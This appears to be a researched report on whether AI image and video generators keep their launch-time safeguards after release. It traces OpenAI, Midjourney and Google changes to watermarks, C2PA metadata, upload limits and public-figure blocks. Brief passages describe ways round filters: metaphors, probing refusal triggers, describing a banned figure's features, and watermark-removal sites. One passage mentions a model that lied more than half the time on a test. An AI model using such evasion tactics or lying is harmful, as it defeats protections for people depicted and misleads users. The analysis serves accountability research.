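# Whether launch-time safeguards on AI image and video generators last after release

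## What do companies promise at launch, and what counts as keeping the promise?

An AI image or video generator turns a written description, often combined with a photograph or clip that the user uploads, into a picture or video. In April 2022 OpenAI gave a small group access to DALL·E 2, which became one of the first generators to reach a wide public. Google, Meta, Midjourney and xAI (the maker of Grok) have since released their own. OpenAI has also added image generation to its chatbot, ChatGPT, and ran a video generator called Sora from December 2024 to April 2026. The same tools that designers use to mock up posters can be used to fabricate a politician's speech or a naked picture of a classmate, so companies usually announce restrictions when they release a generator. Many of these restrictions appear in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's risks, tests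 and safeguards at release.

A launch-time safeguard is any restriction or protection that a company announces when it releases a generator. Some are legal duties or pledges to governments, but most are voluntary, and the company can choose, word and revise those as it likes. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) point out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that society benefits when synthetic images are marked, while providers often want to offer customers unmarked ones. A company may therefore later have reason to weaken a safeguard it promised at release. Whether it kept the promise depends on what the safeguard does and how the company worded the promise.

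### The safeguards and how they work

Staged access means releasing a product to invited or waitlisted users before everyone else. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that, a month into the preview, users had made over 3 million images and the company was beginning to admit up to 1,000 more people a week. A beta followed in July. OpenAI's product page, *DALL·E 2*, describes this approach under the heading "Phased deployment based on learning". A small group can do less damage than a large one, and staff can learn from its behaviour where the filters fail. However, staged access does not restrain users once they are admitted, and it is meant to be temporary.

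An upload restriction limits which photographs or videos, especially of real people, users may give the generator. A model generally needs a photograph to depict a private person, though it may be able to depict a celebrity from its training data. OpenAI rejected uploads containing realistic faces in the DALL·E 2 beta, according to its *DALL·E now available in beta*. Three years later, it barred all video uploads to Sora 2 and restricted images showing a photorealistic person (*Sora 2 System Card*, 2025). A company can replace such a restriction with an attestation, the user's own unchecked statement that the people shown have consented. This informs honest users of the rule but doesn't stop anyone willing to lie. By March 2026, Sora accepted images of people with such an attestation, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*.

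A public-figure block is a rule or filter that stops a generator from depicting well-known real people. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), a language model in the first Sora rewrote each prompt before generation to remove public figures' names, and lists of forbidden words caught other requests. Removing a name from the prompt leaves the face in what the model has learned, so a user can still try to generate it by describing the person. OpenAI hired outsiders for red-teaming, which means trying to make a system break its own rules, and they got past some of Sora's defences with metaphors and suggestive phrasing. Over many attempts, they also worked out which words triggered a refusal.

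Rules on likeness, meaning a person's recognisable appearance or voice, also protect people who are not famous. An opt-in rule bars others from using a person's likeness until that person agrees, while an opt-out rule allows it until they object. Sora 2 launched with an opt-in feature called cameo (later renamed "character") that let people record themselves and decide who could put them in videos. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) explains that the cameo's owner could withdraw permission at any time and could see and delete every video that used it, including other people's drafts. This kind of consent works only if the system recognises that a face belongs to someone who has not agreed, and withdrawing it does not remove copies that others have already downloaded.

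Companies enforce most of these rules with filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes three checks. First, a language model refuses requests that break policy. A second model, trained to reason about the company's content rules, then checks the text and any uploaded image before they reach the generator, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. The final check matters because an innocent-looking prompt can still produce a forbidden image.

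OpenAI tested this stack with prompts written to produce violations. With the stronger of its two models, which it calls Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless image, the filters blocked another 21.9%, and the remaining 1.09% produced a violating image that the user would have seen. For sexual prompts, the filters stopped 89.1%, only 10.4% led to a harmless image, and 0.52% got through. These results don't measure how often violations occur in ordinary traffic, but a user who sends several hundred such prompts should expect a few to succeed.

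The last three safeguards try to tell people where a picture came from, without changing what it shows. A visible watermark is a logo or label on the picture. Viewers need no special software to see it, and it is the only one of the three that works on someone scrolling through a feed. It is also easy to remove. A user can crop it out, and *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, 2025) notes that websites that erased Sora's logo appeared soon after the app did. OpenAI made the Sora logo move around the frame, so cropping it out also removes much of the picture.

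An invisible watermark is a machine-readable signal hidden in the pixels or sound. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the best documented one, Google's SynthID. After the generator has made an image, one neural network (the encoder) alters it too slightly for people to notice. Another (the decoder) can later look for the alteration without needing the original for comparison. The mark can also carry a short message (the payload), which helps establish more about the image's origin. Designers have to trade off durability, message length and image quality, because a mark that survives rougher handling or carries a longer message tends to damage the picture more.

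Gowal and colleagues at Google test how well a mark survives by setting the decoder to wrongly flag only one unmarked image in a thousand. They count the marked images it misses after compression, geometric changes and other everyday edits. Deliberate attacks are a harder problem. An attacker may try to remove the mark, or to forge it on a genuine photograph so that real evidence looks synthetic. The team calls perfect security impossible and aims to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

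C2PA metadata, also called Content Credentials, is a signed record attached to a file to identify the tool that made it. It is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind the standard. The software computes a hash, a short string that changes if the content changes, and the company signs it with a cryptographic key. If anyone later edits the picture or the record, checking software reports the change. But the record is stored alongside the pixels, so someone can delete it. C2PA states in its security guidance that the design offers no protection against complete removal.

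A file usually loses its C2PA record by accident. When a platform re-encodes an upload to save space, the new file often lacks the record. Resizing, changing the format or taking a screenshot can also remove it. Reporters at The Washington Post confirmed that a Sora clip carried its C2PA record, posted the clip to eight large social platforms, and found that none preserved the record.

Because the methods have different weaknesses, companies increasingly combine them. The NSA (2025), the American signals-intelligence agency, and its partner agencies describe a "durable" form of Content Credentials that adds a watermark and a fingerprint, which is a stored description of the content that a system can match to copies found elsewhere. But only 20 of the 60 combinations of metadata, watermark and fingerprint that Microsoft's researchers modelled for *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026)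 gave what they call high-confidence authentication, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. A missing signal also doesn't prove that a picture is real. OpenAI warns on its help page for image verification that an image without any detectable mark may still have come from its own tools.

### Policy, setting and behaviour

A safeguard exists at three levels. The written policy is what the company has published in its rules, system cards and launch posts. The product setting is how the company has configured the software, including whether the upload button accepts a face, which subscribers' outputs get a watermark, and how strict the filters are. Observed behaviour is what the generator produces when someone tests the safeguard.

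OpenAI's launch statement about Sora's provenance marks did not match the product's reported settings or one user's test of its behaviour. In its launch post of September 2025, OpenAI wrote that "All Sora videos also embed C2PA metadata". The Washington Post reported that subscribers to the "pro" plan could download some videos without the visible logo, and that the version for software developers added neither logo nor metadata. In *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, one user described checking downloads with the official C2PA tools and finding metadata only in the videos without the visible logo. That user tested only the Windows web version, and the newspaper did find metadata in its own clip, so the test does not settle what Sora did in general, but it makes the launch post alone weak evidence that all videos carried metadata.

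The setting is the level outsiders see least. For a filter, the setting is a score threshold, and the filter blocks any request or image that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful material but also causes more over-refusal, the blocking of requests that the rules allow. OpenAI published both error rates for Sora 2. On self-harm, its filters missed 0.3% of the unsafe test videos and wrongly blocked 5.4% of the harmless ones. On violence and gore, they missed 4.9% and wrongly blocked 3.0%. If users complain about refusals, a company can quickly raise the threshold, letting through more harmless and more harmful material, without changing its policy.

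### Six outcomes

What happened to a safeguard after release falls under one of six headings.

1. *Kept.* The restriction still applies, to the same users and with the same effect, when somebody last checked.
2. *Tightened.* It covers more cases or has become harder to evade. OpenAI had attached C2PA metadata to its images since 2024, and in May 2026 it added SynthID, because metadata so often goes missing; the announcement is OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).
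3. *Loosened with notice.* The company weakens or removes the safeguard and tells users so at the time. In August 2026 Google made the visible watermark optional in its Gemini app, except in countries whose law requires one, and announced that SynthID and C2PA would stay. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* covered the change.
4. *Changed without notice.* The text or the product changes and the company does not announce it. A small and harmless case is the Sora launch post, which bears the date 30 September 2025 but speaks of "characters", where the system card of the same day has "cameo". OpenAI evidently revised the post and left the date alone.
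5. *Kept in writing but failing in practice.* The policy stands while the product regularly does what the policy rules out. Every filter leaks a little, so a handful of bad images from thousands of hostile prompts is not enough. A failure that an ordinary user can reproduce is.
6. *Ended with the product.* Sora closed on 26 April 2026, and after that date there was no generator left for its safeguards to govern.

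A single safeguard can fall under several of these headings in turn. The headings describe what happened and whether the company told anyone. Whether the company broke its promise is a separate question that depends on how the promise was worded.

### What "at launch" commits a company to

Some promises, such as OpenAI's statement about C2PA metadata in all Sora videos, have no end date or conditions. An ordinary reader will assume that statement applies for as long as Sora exists, though a lawyer might argue that it only describes the product on the day it was written. OpenAI's Images 2.5 card is harder to read that way because it refers to "a continued commitment" to C2PA metadata.

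Other promises are explicitly temporary. When OpenAI opened the first Sora to subscribers, *Sora is here* (2024) stated that "Uploads of people will be limited at launch" and that the company intended to extend the feature to more users as it refined its protections against deepfakes. It did not say when that would happen or how good the protections had to be first. Widening access later would probably break that promise only if the protections had not improved, and OpenAI gave no measure by which an outsider could tell.

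The Sora 2 documents mix promises tied to launch with promises that have no stated time limit, sometimes in neighbouring sentences. OpenAI wrote, "At launch, all outputs carry a visible watermark", but put no such limit on the next sentence, which is about metadata. In the system card, OpenAI described the public-figure block, the ban on turning one video into another and the consent rule for real people as safeguards "for our initial launch", and later added that "specific mitigations may change in the future".

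That last clause is more sensibly read as a warning that details will change, with more weight given to what the company wrote about each safeguard, because a strict reading would excuse any change at all. By March 2026, Digital Watch reported, OpenAI was describing visible watermarks on "many" Sora outputs, where it had earlier written "all". The words "at launch" had left room for that loosening. If OpenAI had dropped the metadata instead, it could have cited only the general clause in its defense.

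## How can an outsider tell that a safeguard has changed?

Only the company can see its own settings, so outsiders have to rely on documents, which record what the company told the public, and outputs, which show what the generator did on a particular day. They need both, because a company can change a filter without changing its published rule.

### Documents and what they prove

Two dated versions of a text are the simplest evidence. If they differ, the company changed the wording between those dates, but the comparison doesn't show the exact day, or whether the product changed then, earlier or not at all. For example, comparing OpenAI's Sora safety pages of September 2025 and March 2026 dates the arrival of stronger controls over cameos only to within six months. A first set came soon after launch. 9to5Mac reported that Bill Peebles, who led Sora at OpenAI, had announced controls to address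 a gap in the original feature that let other users make a person's cameo voice political views the person rejected.

Companies seldom keep old versions of their web pages online, so outsiders depend on copies. A web archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves a copy of a page and records when it was captured. The company can't revise that copy afterwards, so it is the best proof of the page's wording at that time. But captures come at irregular intervals, so the archive misses any change that a company makes and reverses between two of them.

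A PDF system card is nearly as good, because its text is fixed and dated. It may also include test results. For the Sora 2 card, OpenAI generated test videos with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse requests, and counted how many the filters caught. The results therefore describe only the filters at launch, as measured by the company that built them. OpenAI's March 2026 safety page gives no error rates for comparison, and Digital Watch noted at the time that the page offered no external evaluation.

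Release notes date individual changes, but the company chooses what to list, and it has more reason to advertise a new feature than a weaker filter. Notes from other firms can fill some gaps. A week after Sora 2 came out, Flora, a company that offered the model in its own software, published *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025), which listed the restrictions it had met in OpenAI's API, the interface through which other programs use a model. The note also gave early warning of a loosening by mentioning that a setting to bypass the limit to content suitable for under-18s was coming.

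A company could make changes to its safeguards easier to detect by promising to announce every one. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the launch post for the Sora app, OpenAI promised to "openly communicate any changes" in how it made money from Sora, but it made no such promise about watermarks, uploads or the use of people's likenesses.

### Who keeps watch?

Several projects track AI companies' documents automatically. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU*, a collection run from the University of Bremen, checks 56 documents from 12 services twice a day, so it can date a change to within about half a day. The collection began on 11 November 2025, six weeks after Sora 2's launch. It covers the European Union, whereas Sora 2 opened first in the United States and Canada. The software has also stopped collecting some documents properly, and the organisers ask volunteers to help restore them.

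An older collection, Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, was running when Sora 2 came out. A law clinic at Sciences Po in Paris started it in September 2023, and volunteers later took it over. It followed 141 documents from 48 services until it stopped on 1 December 2025, almost four months before OpenAI published its second Sora safety page. Both collections concentrate on terms and policies, so they could easily miss OpenAI's promise about watermarks, which appeared in a launch announcement.

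Automatic comparison also flags many trivial changes, so a person still has to decide which ones matter. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* covers 59 AI platforms and more than 9,000 provisions. Its record of OpenAI's service terms starts on 11 May 2026, about two weeks after Sora closed. The first change it logged there was the removal of a language menu from the top of the page, and it later logged the menu's return.

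The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, has people judge whether a safeguard has changed. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases from the group's Watchtower dashboard. In one, xAI published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company argued that the rule didn't apply to a coding model, but anyone could see that the score exceeded the limit.

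Gallagher's cases all concern company frameworks for severe risks from advanced AI, not image or video generators. Safeguards on generators are also harder to track this way because companies' promises about them rarely include a number. A phrase such as "measures to block depictions of public figures" sets no failure rate that would count as a breach. Public lists of broken promises may even encourage vagueness, since it is harder to catch a company breaking a vague promise.

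### Two Sora safety pages, point by point

None of these trackers replaces a close reading of the documents. OpenAI's September page, *Launching Sora responsibly*, and its successor, *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), have nearly the same structure, which makes them easy to compare. "Kept (text)" in the table means only that the wording remains.

| Subject | 30 September 2025 | 23 March 2026 | Outcome |
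|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | On all outputs "at launch" | On "many outputs", moving and with the creator's name | Changed without notice |
| C2PA metadata and tracing tools | Metadata on all videos; internal search tools | Same wording | Kept (text) |
| Photographs of people | No mention; system card restricts them | Allowed after attestation | Loosened with notice |
| Use of a person's character | Owner gives and withdraws permission, sees and deletes videos | Same, plus optional stricter limits | Tightened |
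| Public-figure block | "Measures to block", except for characters | Same in substance | Kept (text) |
| Feed and teenagers | Feed "appropriate for teens" | Feed for all users, with filtering on teen accounts | Changed without notice |
| Harmful content and audio | Checks on prompts, frames and speech | Same wording | Kept (text) |
| Reporting and blocking | Reports cover videos, profiles and comments | Also direct messages and characters; blocking stops use of a character | Tightened |

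The watermark row shows the clearest loosening in the text, though OpenAI did not describe it as one. Someone who read only the March page would learn that many videos had a visible watermark, but not that OpenAI had earlier promised one on all of them. Both pages also state that every video "includes both visible and invisible provenance signals". The September page supported this by saying that all outputs had a visible watermark. Under the March wording, any video without one would need another visible signal, and OpenAI named none. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI rewrote the sentence about watermarks and overlooked the one about provenance signals.

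The product may well have changed before the text did, since The Washington Post had already reported in 2025 that some paying subscribers could download videos without the logo. The September promise is also less certain than it looks, because in its system card of the same day OpenAI promised a visible mark only on videos downloaded from the Sora website or app. An unmarked video made through the API was therefore consistent with the system card but not with the safety page.

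With photographs of people, the danger is the opposite, because a loosened safeguard can look like a new feature. The September page doesn't mention upload limits, so the March passage on making videos from photos of family and friends seems only to add something. The restriction appears in the system card and in the launch-day press. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), users could start from a photo only if it showed no people. OpenAI announced the change in March and made it subject to tighter filters than for characters and a watermark on every such video that a user shared. It also mentioned stricter treatment of pictures of children, but the system card had already described tighter thresholds for any upload that seemed to show a minor.

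For teenagers, the change is harder to classify. According to the system card, OpenAI used classifiers at launch to try to keep the whole public feed within its rules for under-18s, whatever the viewer's age. The March page describes a feed suited to all users and a further filter on teen accounts. This suggests that adults could now see some videos that teenagers could not, which would loosen the safeguard for adults and might change nothing for teenagers. The safest label is "changed without notice", and only a test with both adult and teen accounts could support a more specific one.

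Even the two rows marked "tightened" should be read with some caution. The stricter limits on characters covered major changes to a person's appearance and embarrassing situations, but they protected only people who turned them on. OpenAI also dropped its stated goal of giving people control of their likeness "end-to-end" and promised "strong control" instead. The change to reporting may be only an improved description, because the system card had already listed messaging among the parts of the app where OpenAI acted against misuse, and users may have been able to report direct messages from the start.

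### A new text under an old date

The September page has changed slightly since September, and the comparison depends on its original wording. The later copy adds a banner about Sora's closure in April 2026. A less obvious addition is the word "characters", an anachronism that also appears in the launch post. The March page explains that characters were "formerly known as the cameo feature", and OpenAI's system card kept the old name even in its web version.

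A trademark dispute helps date the edit. Cameo, a company that sells personalised videos, sued OpenAI for using its name. In November 2025 a federal judge, Eumi K. Lee, temporarily ordered OpenAI to stop using it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Temporarily Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ in Sora IP Lawsuit*, 2025). In February 2026 she barred OpenAI from using the name while the case continued (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI therefore probably revised the September page after the first order, which came more than seven weeks after the date printed on the page.

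Press quotations from the first days after launch confirm that OpenAI reworded its launch documents. *OpenAI's Sora 2 Lets You Put Yourself in an AI-Generated Video* (Jackson, 2025) quoted the launch post on 1 October as "we think cameos will reinforce community". That sentence now has "characters" instead of "cameos".

The motive here was harmless, but a company that replaces one word on a dated page could have replaced others. An archived capture from October 2025 would settle the wording of the whole page, and a quotation from that time can settle the wording of a single sentence. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* quoted OpenAI's watermark promise that month, "At launch, all outputs carry a visible watermark", followed by the sentence about metadata. Both sentences match the later copy word for word. For the March page, Digital Watch's summary from that month confirms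 the words "many outputs" and the attestation rule. These sources establish that the wording changed from "all" to "many".

Other sentences on the September page are less certain to date from launch. The page says users can set preferences for their character, such as always wearing a fedora, but 9to5Mac wrote that people at launch had almost no control over their cameo once they had given permission. Either OpenAI added the fedora sentence later, or a basic version of the setting existed and 9to5Mac considered it minor. If OpenAI added the sentence later, the protection at launch was weaker than the September page suggests, and the later tightening was larger than it appears.

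Quotations can mislead too. *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine*, a review from the app's first days, reproduces OpenAI's list of signals for choosing videos in the feed. A later copy of OpenAI's *Sora feed philosophy* has an extra signal, a user's instruction to "see less content like this". OpenAI may have added it, or *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* may have shortened the passage. A mismatch between a quotation and a page therefore doesn't prove that the page changed, though a match is strong evidence that the wording is original.

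### What tests can show

A small test can be enough to prove that an ordinary user can get around a safeguard. 404 Media tried three websites that offered to remove Sora's watermark, and all three did so within seconds. Showing that a safeguard works, or that it has weakened since the last test, takes much more testing.

The result of a safeguard test can depend on the prompt. Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, told 404 Media that Sora blocked prompts mentioning Hitler, but that users got round this by describing his hair, uniform and moustache. Two reporters testing the filter on the same day could therefore have reached opposite conclusions if one typed the name and the other typed the description.

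Chance also affects the results, because a generator can produce a different video each time it receives the same prompt. Suppose that 4% of a tester's forbidden prompts get through, roughly the share of sexual videos without a real person's likeness that Sora 2's filters missed in OpenAI's tests. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 66% chance (0.96^10) that ten of them produce no violation. If two reporters each make ten attempts, there is a 45% chance that one finds a failure and the other finds none, even though the filter has not changed. By the standard formula, a tester needs about 550 prompts on each occasion to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 4% to 8%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and few newsrooms test on that scale.

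Testers would naturally send so many prompts through an API, but the API may have different rules from the app. In October 2025 Flora said that Sora's API banned generating any real person and rejected every uploaded image with a human face. Developers complained in a forum thread, *Sora 2 API*, that they could not use cameos through the API, while app users could put consenting people in their videos. Yet The Washington Post found that videos from the API version had neither the logo nor the metadata. A test through the API would therefore have made the app look stricter about likeness and laxer about watermarks than it was. Results can also depend on the account, since OpenAI applied tighter thresholds to users it believed to be under 18.

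Researchers can measure what people have already posted instead of prompting the generator themselves. This captures real use, but people don't post at random. As *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* points out, the clips that spread are usually the best ones or the most blatant violations. Files can also change before researchers collect them. 404 Media described an AI-generated video of a woman proposing to a stranger on the subway. One copy on TikTok had almost 5 million likes and no watermark. Researchers can't tell from the missing watermark alone whether the generator left it off or someone removed it later.

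News reports probably cover failures more than successes, because a filter that works is seldom a story, so a series of reports is a poor guide to change over time. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this tendency is. Just after launch, *Sora and the Big Bright Screen Slop Machine* found that "by all reports" OpenAI was keeping real people out of videos unless they had agreed. By 20 October, MPR News (2025) was covering a complaint from the actor Bryan Cranston. The block may have weakened in those three weeks, or it may have been failing since the first day without affecting anyone famous until later.

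A retest can separate those possibilities if the tester keeps the prompts, the product and the type of account the same. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system to do this for text, tracking refusals over time on more than 400 social issues. They tested two of OpenAI's language models, its moderation tool, and the Chinese model DeepSeek in two languages. The method detected changes in company policy, including some the companies had not announced. Reuters later used a much smaller retest to check xAI's new restrictions on Grok. Image generators take more work to monitor than text models because they can accept a forbidden request and return a harmless picture, so someone has to judge each result as well as count refusals.

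## Do invitation lists and upload restrictions last?

Companies usually announce when they admit more people or accept a new kind of upload, because both changes attract customers. Changes to access and upload restrictions are therefore easier to date than changes to other safeguards. OpenAI fully or partly lifted most of the restrictions of this kind on DALL·E 2 and Sora 2 within six months of imposing them. It is less clear whether the safeguards that replaced them protected people equally well.

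### DALL·E 2's waitlist

OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 on 6 April 2022 as a research project, and Fortune (2022) reported that only a screened group of testers could use it. The group had 200 people, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). On 18 May the company began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist. On 20 July it started inviting a million more and selling credits. It dropped the waitlist in September, when more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day.

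OpenAI widened access to DALL·E 2 in very uneven steps. At 1,000 people a week, it would have admitted about 9,000 between 18 May and 20 July, and the next step was more than a hundred times larger. The company hoped to speed up during the preview, so the real number may have been higher. Even so, its knowledge of misuse before the beta came from a small group, and it had chosen the first members because it trusted them. DALL·E 2 also became a paid product quickly, in 105 days. Fortune noted that OpenAI's language research had often reached commercial products within about 18 months.

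In May OpenAI reported that less than 0.05% of the images that preview users had downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* (2022) applied these percentages to all 3 million images made by then and estimated about 450 violations. That estimate is probably too high for the images OpenAI counted, since users presumably downloaded or shared only some of what they made. It also leaves out unflagged violations.

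At the same rate, September's 2 million images a day would have included up to 300 confirmed violations. A waitlist limits that number even if the filters never improve, and OpenAI gave up this protection when it ended the list. It justified this by saying that real-world use had taught it to build filters that rejected sexual, violent and other banned content more reliably, and to detect misuse in new ways. The announcement didn't include a new violation rate, so outsiders couldn't judge whether better filters made up for the extra users.

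Counting from 6 April, access by invitation lasted between 148 and 177 days. The exact length is uncertain because OpenAI's timeline says only that the waitlist ended in September. The timeline is also unreliable. It puts the preview for 200 people in March, the intake of 1,000 people a week in April and the beta in June, all earlier than the dated announcements.

### Three rules on realistic faces

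During the DALL·E 2 preview, OpenAI asked users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. Its wording in May covered only sharing, though The Decoder described the request as a ban on generating faces. OpenAI linked the request to biases the model had picked up from its training data, and planned to keep it for "the current phase".

OpenAI dropped the request 34 days later, on 21 June, while the product was still in closed testing. In an email to testers, which Vice obtained, OpenAI wrote about deception instead of bias and described two new measures to reduce that risk. The system would block likenesses of all public figures, rather than only political ones, and would reject uploaded photographs of faces. OpenAI did not announce its technique for making pictures of people more diverse until the beta on 20 July. Testers could therefore share realistic faces a month before the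 company told the public of any remedy for bias, the problem it had first cited.

The block on face uploads seems to have been new in June, so it was a launch-time safeguard of the July beta but not of the April preview. OpenAI later reported that some users "miss" editing pictures of themselves and that a reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL·E to show patients possible results, which suggests that face uploads had been allowed before then.

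That account comes from OpenAI's email of 19 September 2022 allowing face uploads again, which the blog Nono.MA (2022) reproduced in *Editing photos with faces on DALL·E is back*. Besides the surgeon, OpenAI cited people who wanted to try hairstyles or change the background of family photos, and filmmakers who wanted to edit scenes with actors. It said its filters had become better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content while raising fewer false alarms. The content policy still prohibited uploading pictures of people without their consent. Gizmodo (2022), which also obtained the email, found users posting pictures of themselves as a wrestler and a dungeon master within a day or so. Those examples are harmless, but people who upload someone else's face without permission have less reason to post the results.

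The upload block lasted 90 days, or 61 counting from the beta. OpenAI had cited the block in June as one of two reasons it was now safe to share realistic faces, but it did not restore the limit on sharing when it removed the block. Each change may have looked modest compared with the rule it replaced, but in 166 days OpenAI went from asking DALL·E 2 users not to share any realistic faces to letting them upload and edit real ones.

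### Uploads of people in two versions of Sora

When OpenAI opened the first Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December 2024, it let only a small set of invited testers upload photographs and videos of people. Other subscribers could still generate invented people from a written prompt, although ABC News' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* reported that only the testers could make videos of humans. In its system card, OpenAI called the test a "likeness pilot" and said it would watch the participants closely and not let them upload images of minors.

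Everyone else received a message that their account "does not currently support creating videos with uploaded media containing people", which a subscriber quoted in the forum thread *Sora not allowing image with 'people'*. The block also applied to invented people, as another subscriber in the same thread complained that Sora had refused a picture made with OpenAI's own DALL·E 3. Users there disagreed about who was exempt. One recalled a notice that only subscribers to the Pro plan, which cost $200 a month, could upload media showing people, while another had read that even Pro accounts could not. If the first user was right, OpenAI was choosing its testers at least partly by which plan they paid for.

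OpenAI had said it intended to let more users upload media showing people. But 295 days later it released Sora 2 with stricter upload rules, which left cameos as the only permitted way to put a real person in a video. The first Sora remained available alongside Sora 2 until OpenAI withdrew it in the United States on 13 March 2026, according to the forum notice *Sora 1 Sunset for US users on March 13, 2026*. OpenAI does not seem to have announced a date when all users could upload media showing people.

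Sora 2's ban on video uploads was the first restriction to be relaxed. On 29 October 2025 OpenAI introduced "character cameos", which let users turn an uploaded clip of a pet or an object into a reusable character. The feature did not accept humans, according to BGR's *Sora Gets Character Cameos, Invite-Free Access, And Expands To New Markets* (2025). OpenAI presented it as a creative tool, and a reader could easily have missed that it relaxed a restriction from the system card 29 days earlier.

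OpenAI took longer to allow uploads of photographs of people. Its safety page of 23 March 2026 describes the new permission but doesn't give the date it took effect, so the restriction lasted at most 174 days. apiyis.pages.dev's *Sora 2 Character Creation New Rules* (2026) reported on 26 January that Sora still rejected every photo with a face, which would make the minimum 118 days. This evidence is weak because the publisher sells access to video models and may have confused the app's rules with the API's. It also wrongly stated that nobody could open a cameo to the public, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had done so.

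An undated AI Engineering post, *Sora Now Allows Real‑Person Photo Uploads for Video Generation*, described the change as it was introduced. Only eligible users could upload photos of people, they had to tick a consent box, and Sora stylised the result. When AI Engineering tried the feature, the filters let only a small fraction of uploads through. By this account, the restriction loosened much less in practice than the new rules suggested.

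### Invitation codes and free trials

OpenAI gave two reasons for making the Sora 2 app invitation-only. In the system card, it listed "limited invitations" among the cautious steps of its rollout. In the launch post, it said invitations would "make sure you come in with your friends". The two reasons are compatible, but an invitation list meant to bring in groups of friends can end once enough friends have joined, whether or not the filters are ready.

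After 29 days of requiring invite codes, OpenAI posted on 29 October that people in the United States, Canada, Japan and Korea could join Sora without one for a "limited time only". MacRumors' *OpenAI's Sora App Adds Character Cameos and Video Stitching Tools* (2025) still called the app invite-only on 30 October, and on 4 November Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Brings Sora Video-Generating App to Android Devices* (2025) reported that the new Android version required a code at first. It is unclear when OpenAI dropped codes permanently. The codes had not kept public interest small, since BGR reported that Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had.

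Midjourney, by contrast, tightened access. Its chief executive, David Holz, suspended free trials on 28 March 2023, citing "extraordinary demand and trial abuse". Fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest and of the Pope in a designer coat had just spread widely, and BGR's *AI image generator Midjourney ends free trials after deepfakes of Trump* (2023) linked the suspension to the Trump pictures in its headline.

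Holz denied that Midjourney ended its free trials because of deepfakes. He told Gizmodo, in *Midjourney Shuts Down Free Trial Access Amid Deepfake Bonanza*, that people were creating throwaway accounts to get free images during a shortage of graphics processors, which slowed the service for paying users. His account is supported by what happened when Midjourney briefly restored the trials with "new safeties", one of which was a requirement for an active email address. Trial users also had access only to an older model, and Holz attributed the recent political fakes to version 5, which was for subscribers. Ending the trials may have reduced misuse a little, but Midjourney did it to protect its service and could reverse the decision once it had enough processors.

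Restrictions can also end in one country and continue in another. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Any chance Veo2 lifting restrictions on using human images?*, users complained that the company's Veo 2 video generator rejected pictures of people. A later reply said that the "issue" was resolved and that only images of children remained unsupported, but another user still received a message that Google did not permit images of people in their country. It is unclear from the word "issue" whether Google had lifted a safeguard or fixed a fault.

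| Restriction | Start | End | Days | Reason given | Replacement safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2: invited users and waitlist | 6 April 2022 | September 2022 | 148–177 | Lessons from use had improved safety systems | Stronger filters and misuse detection |
| DALL·E 2: no sharing of realistic faces | Between 6 April and 18 May 2022 | 21 June 2022 | 34–76 | New measures against deception | Block on face uploads; wider public-figure block |
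| DALL·E 2: no face uploads | 21 June 2022 | 19 September 2022 | 90 | Users' requests; better filters | Stronger filters; consent rule in the policy |
| Midjourney: no free trials | 28 March 2023 | Unclear | Unclear | For imposing it: throwaway accounts and a processor shortage | None |
| First Sora: uploads of people only in a pilot | 9 December 2024 | Unclear; US withdrawal 13 March 2026 | Up to 459 in the US | For imposing it: risk of deepfakes | None announced |
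| Sora 2: invitation codes | 30 September 2025 | 29 October 2025, for a "limited time" in four countries | 29 | None in the announcement | None announced |
| Sora 2: no video uploads | 30 September 2025 | 29 October 2025, in part | 29 | A new creative feature | Objects and animals only |
| Sora 2: no photographs of people | 30 September 2025 | By 23 March 2026 | Probably 118–174 | Stronger guardrails; more creative expression | Attestation, stricter filters, watermark on shared videos |

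### Did the replacements do the same job?

An upload block is crude, but it only has to detect whether a picture shows a realistic person, because it rejects the picture whether or not that person consented. Once a company accepts photographs of people, it has to distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones, and neither an attestation nor a filter can verify that the person in the picture agreed.

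Someone could upload a photo of a former partner, tick the consent box and ask for a video of that person dancing at a party. A filter for sexual, violent or fraudulent content would allow the video, but the old block would have stopped it. OpenAI's replacement therefore focused on the most harmful videos and gave up much of the protection against milder ones that the person shown never wanted.

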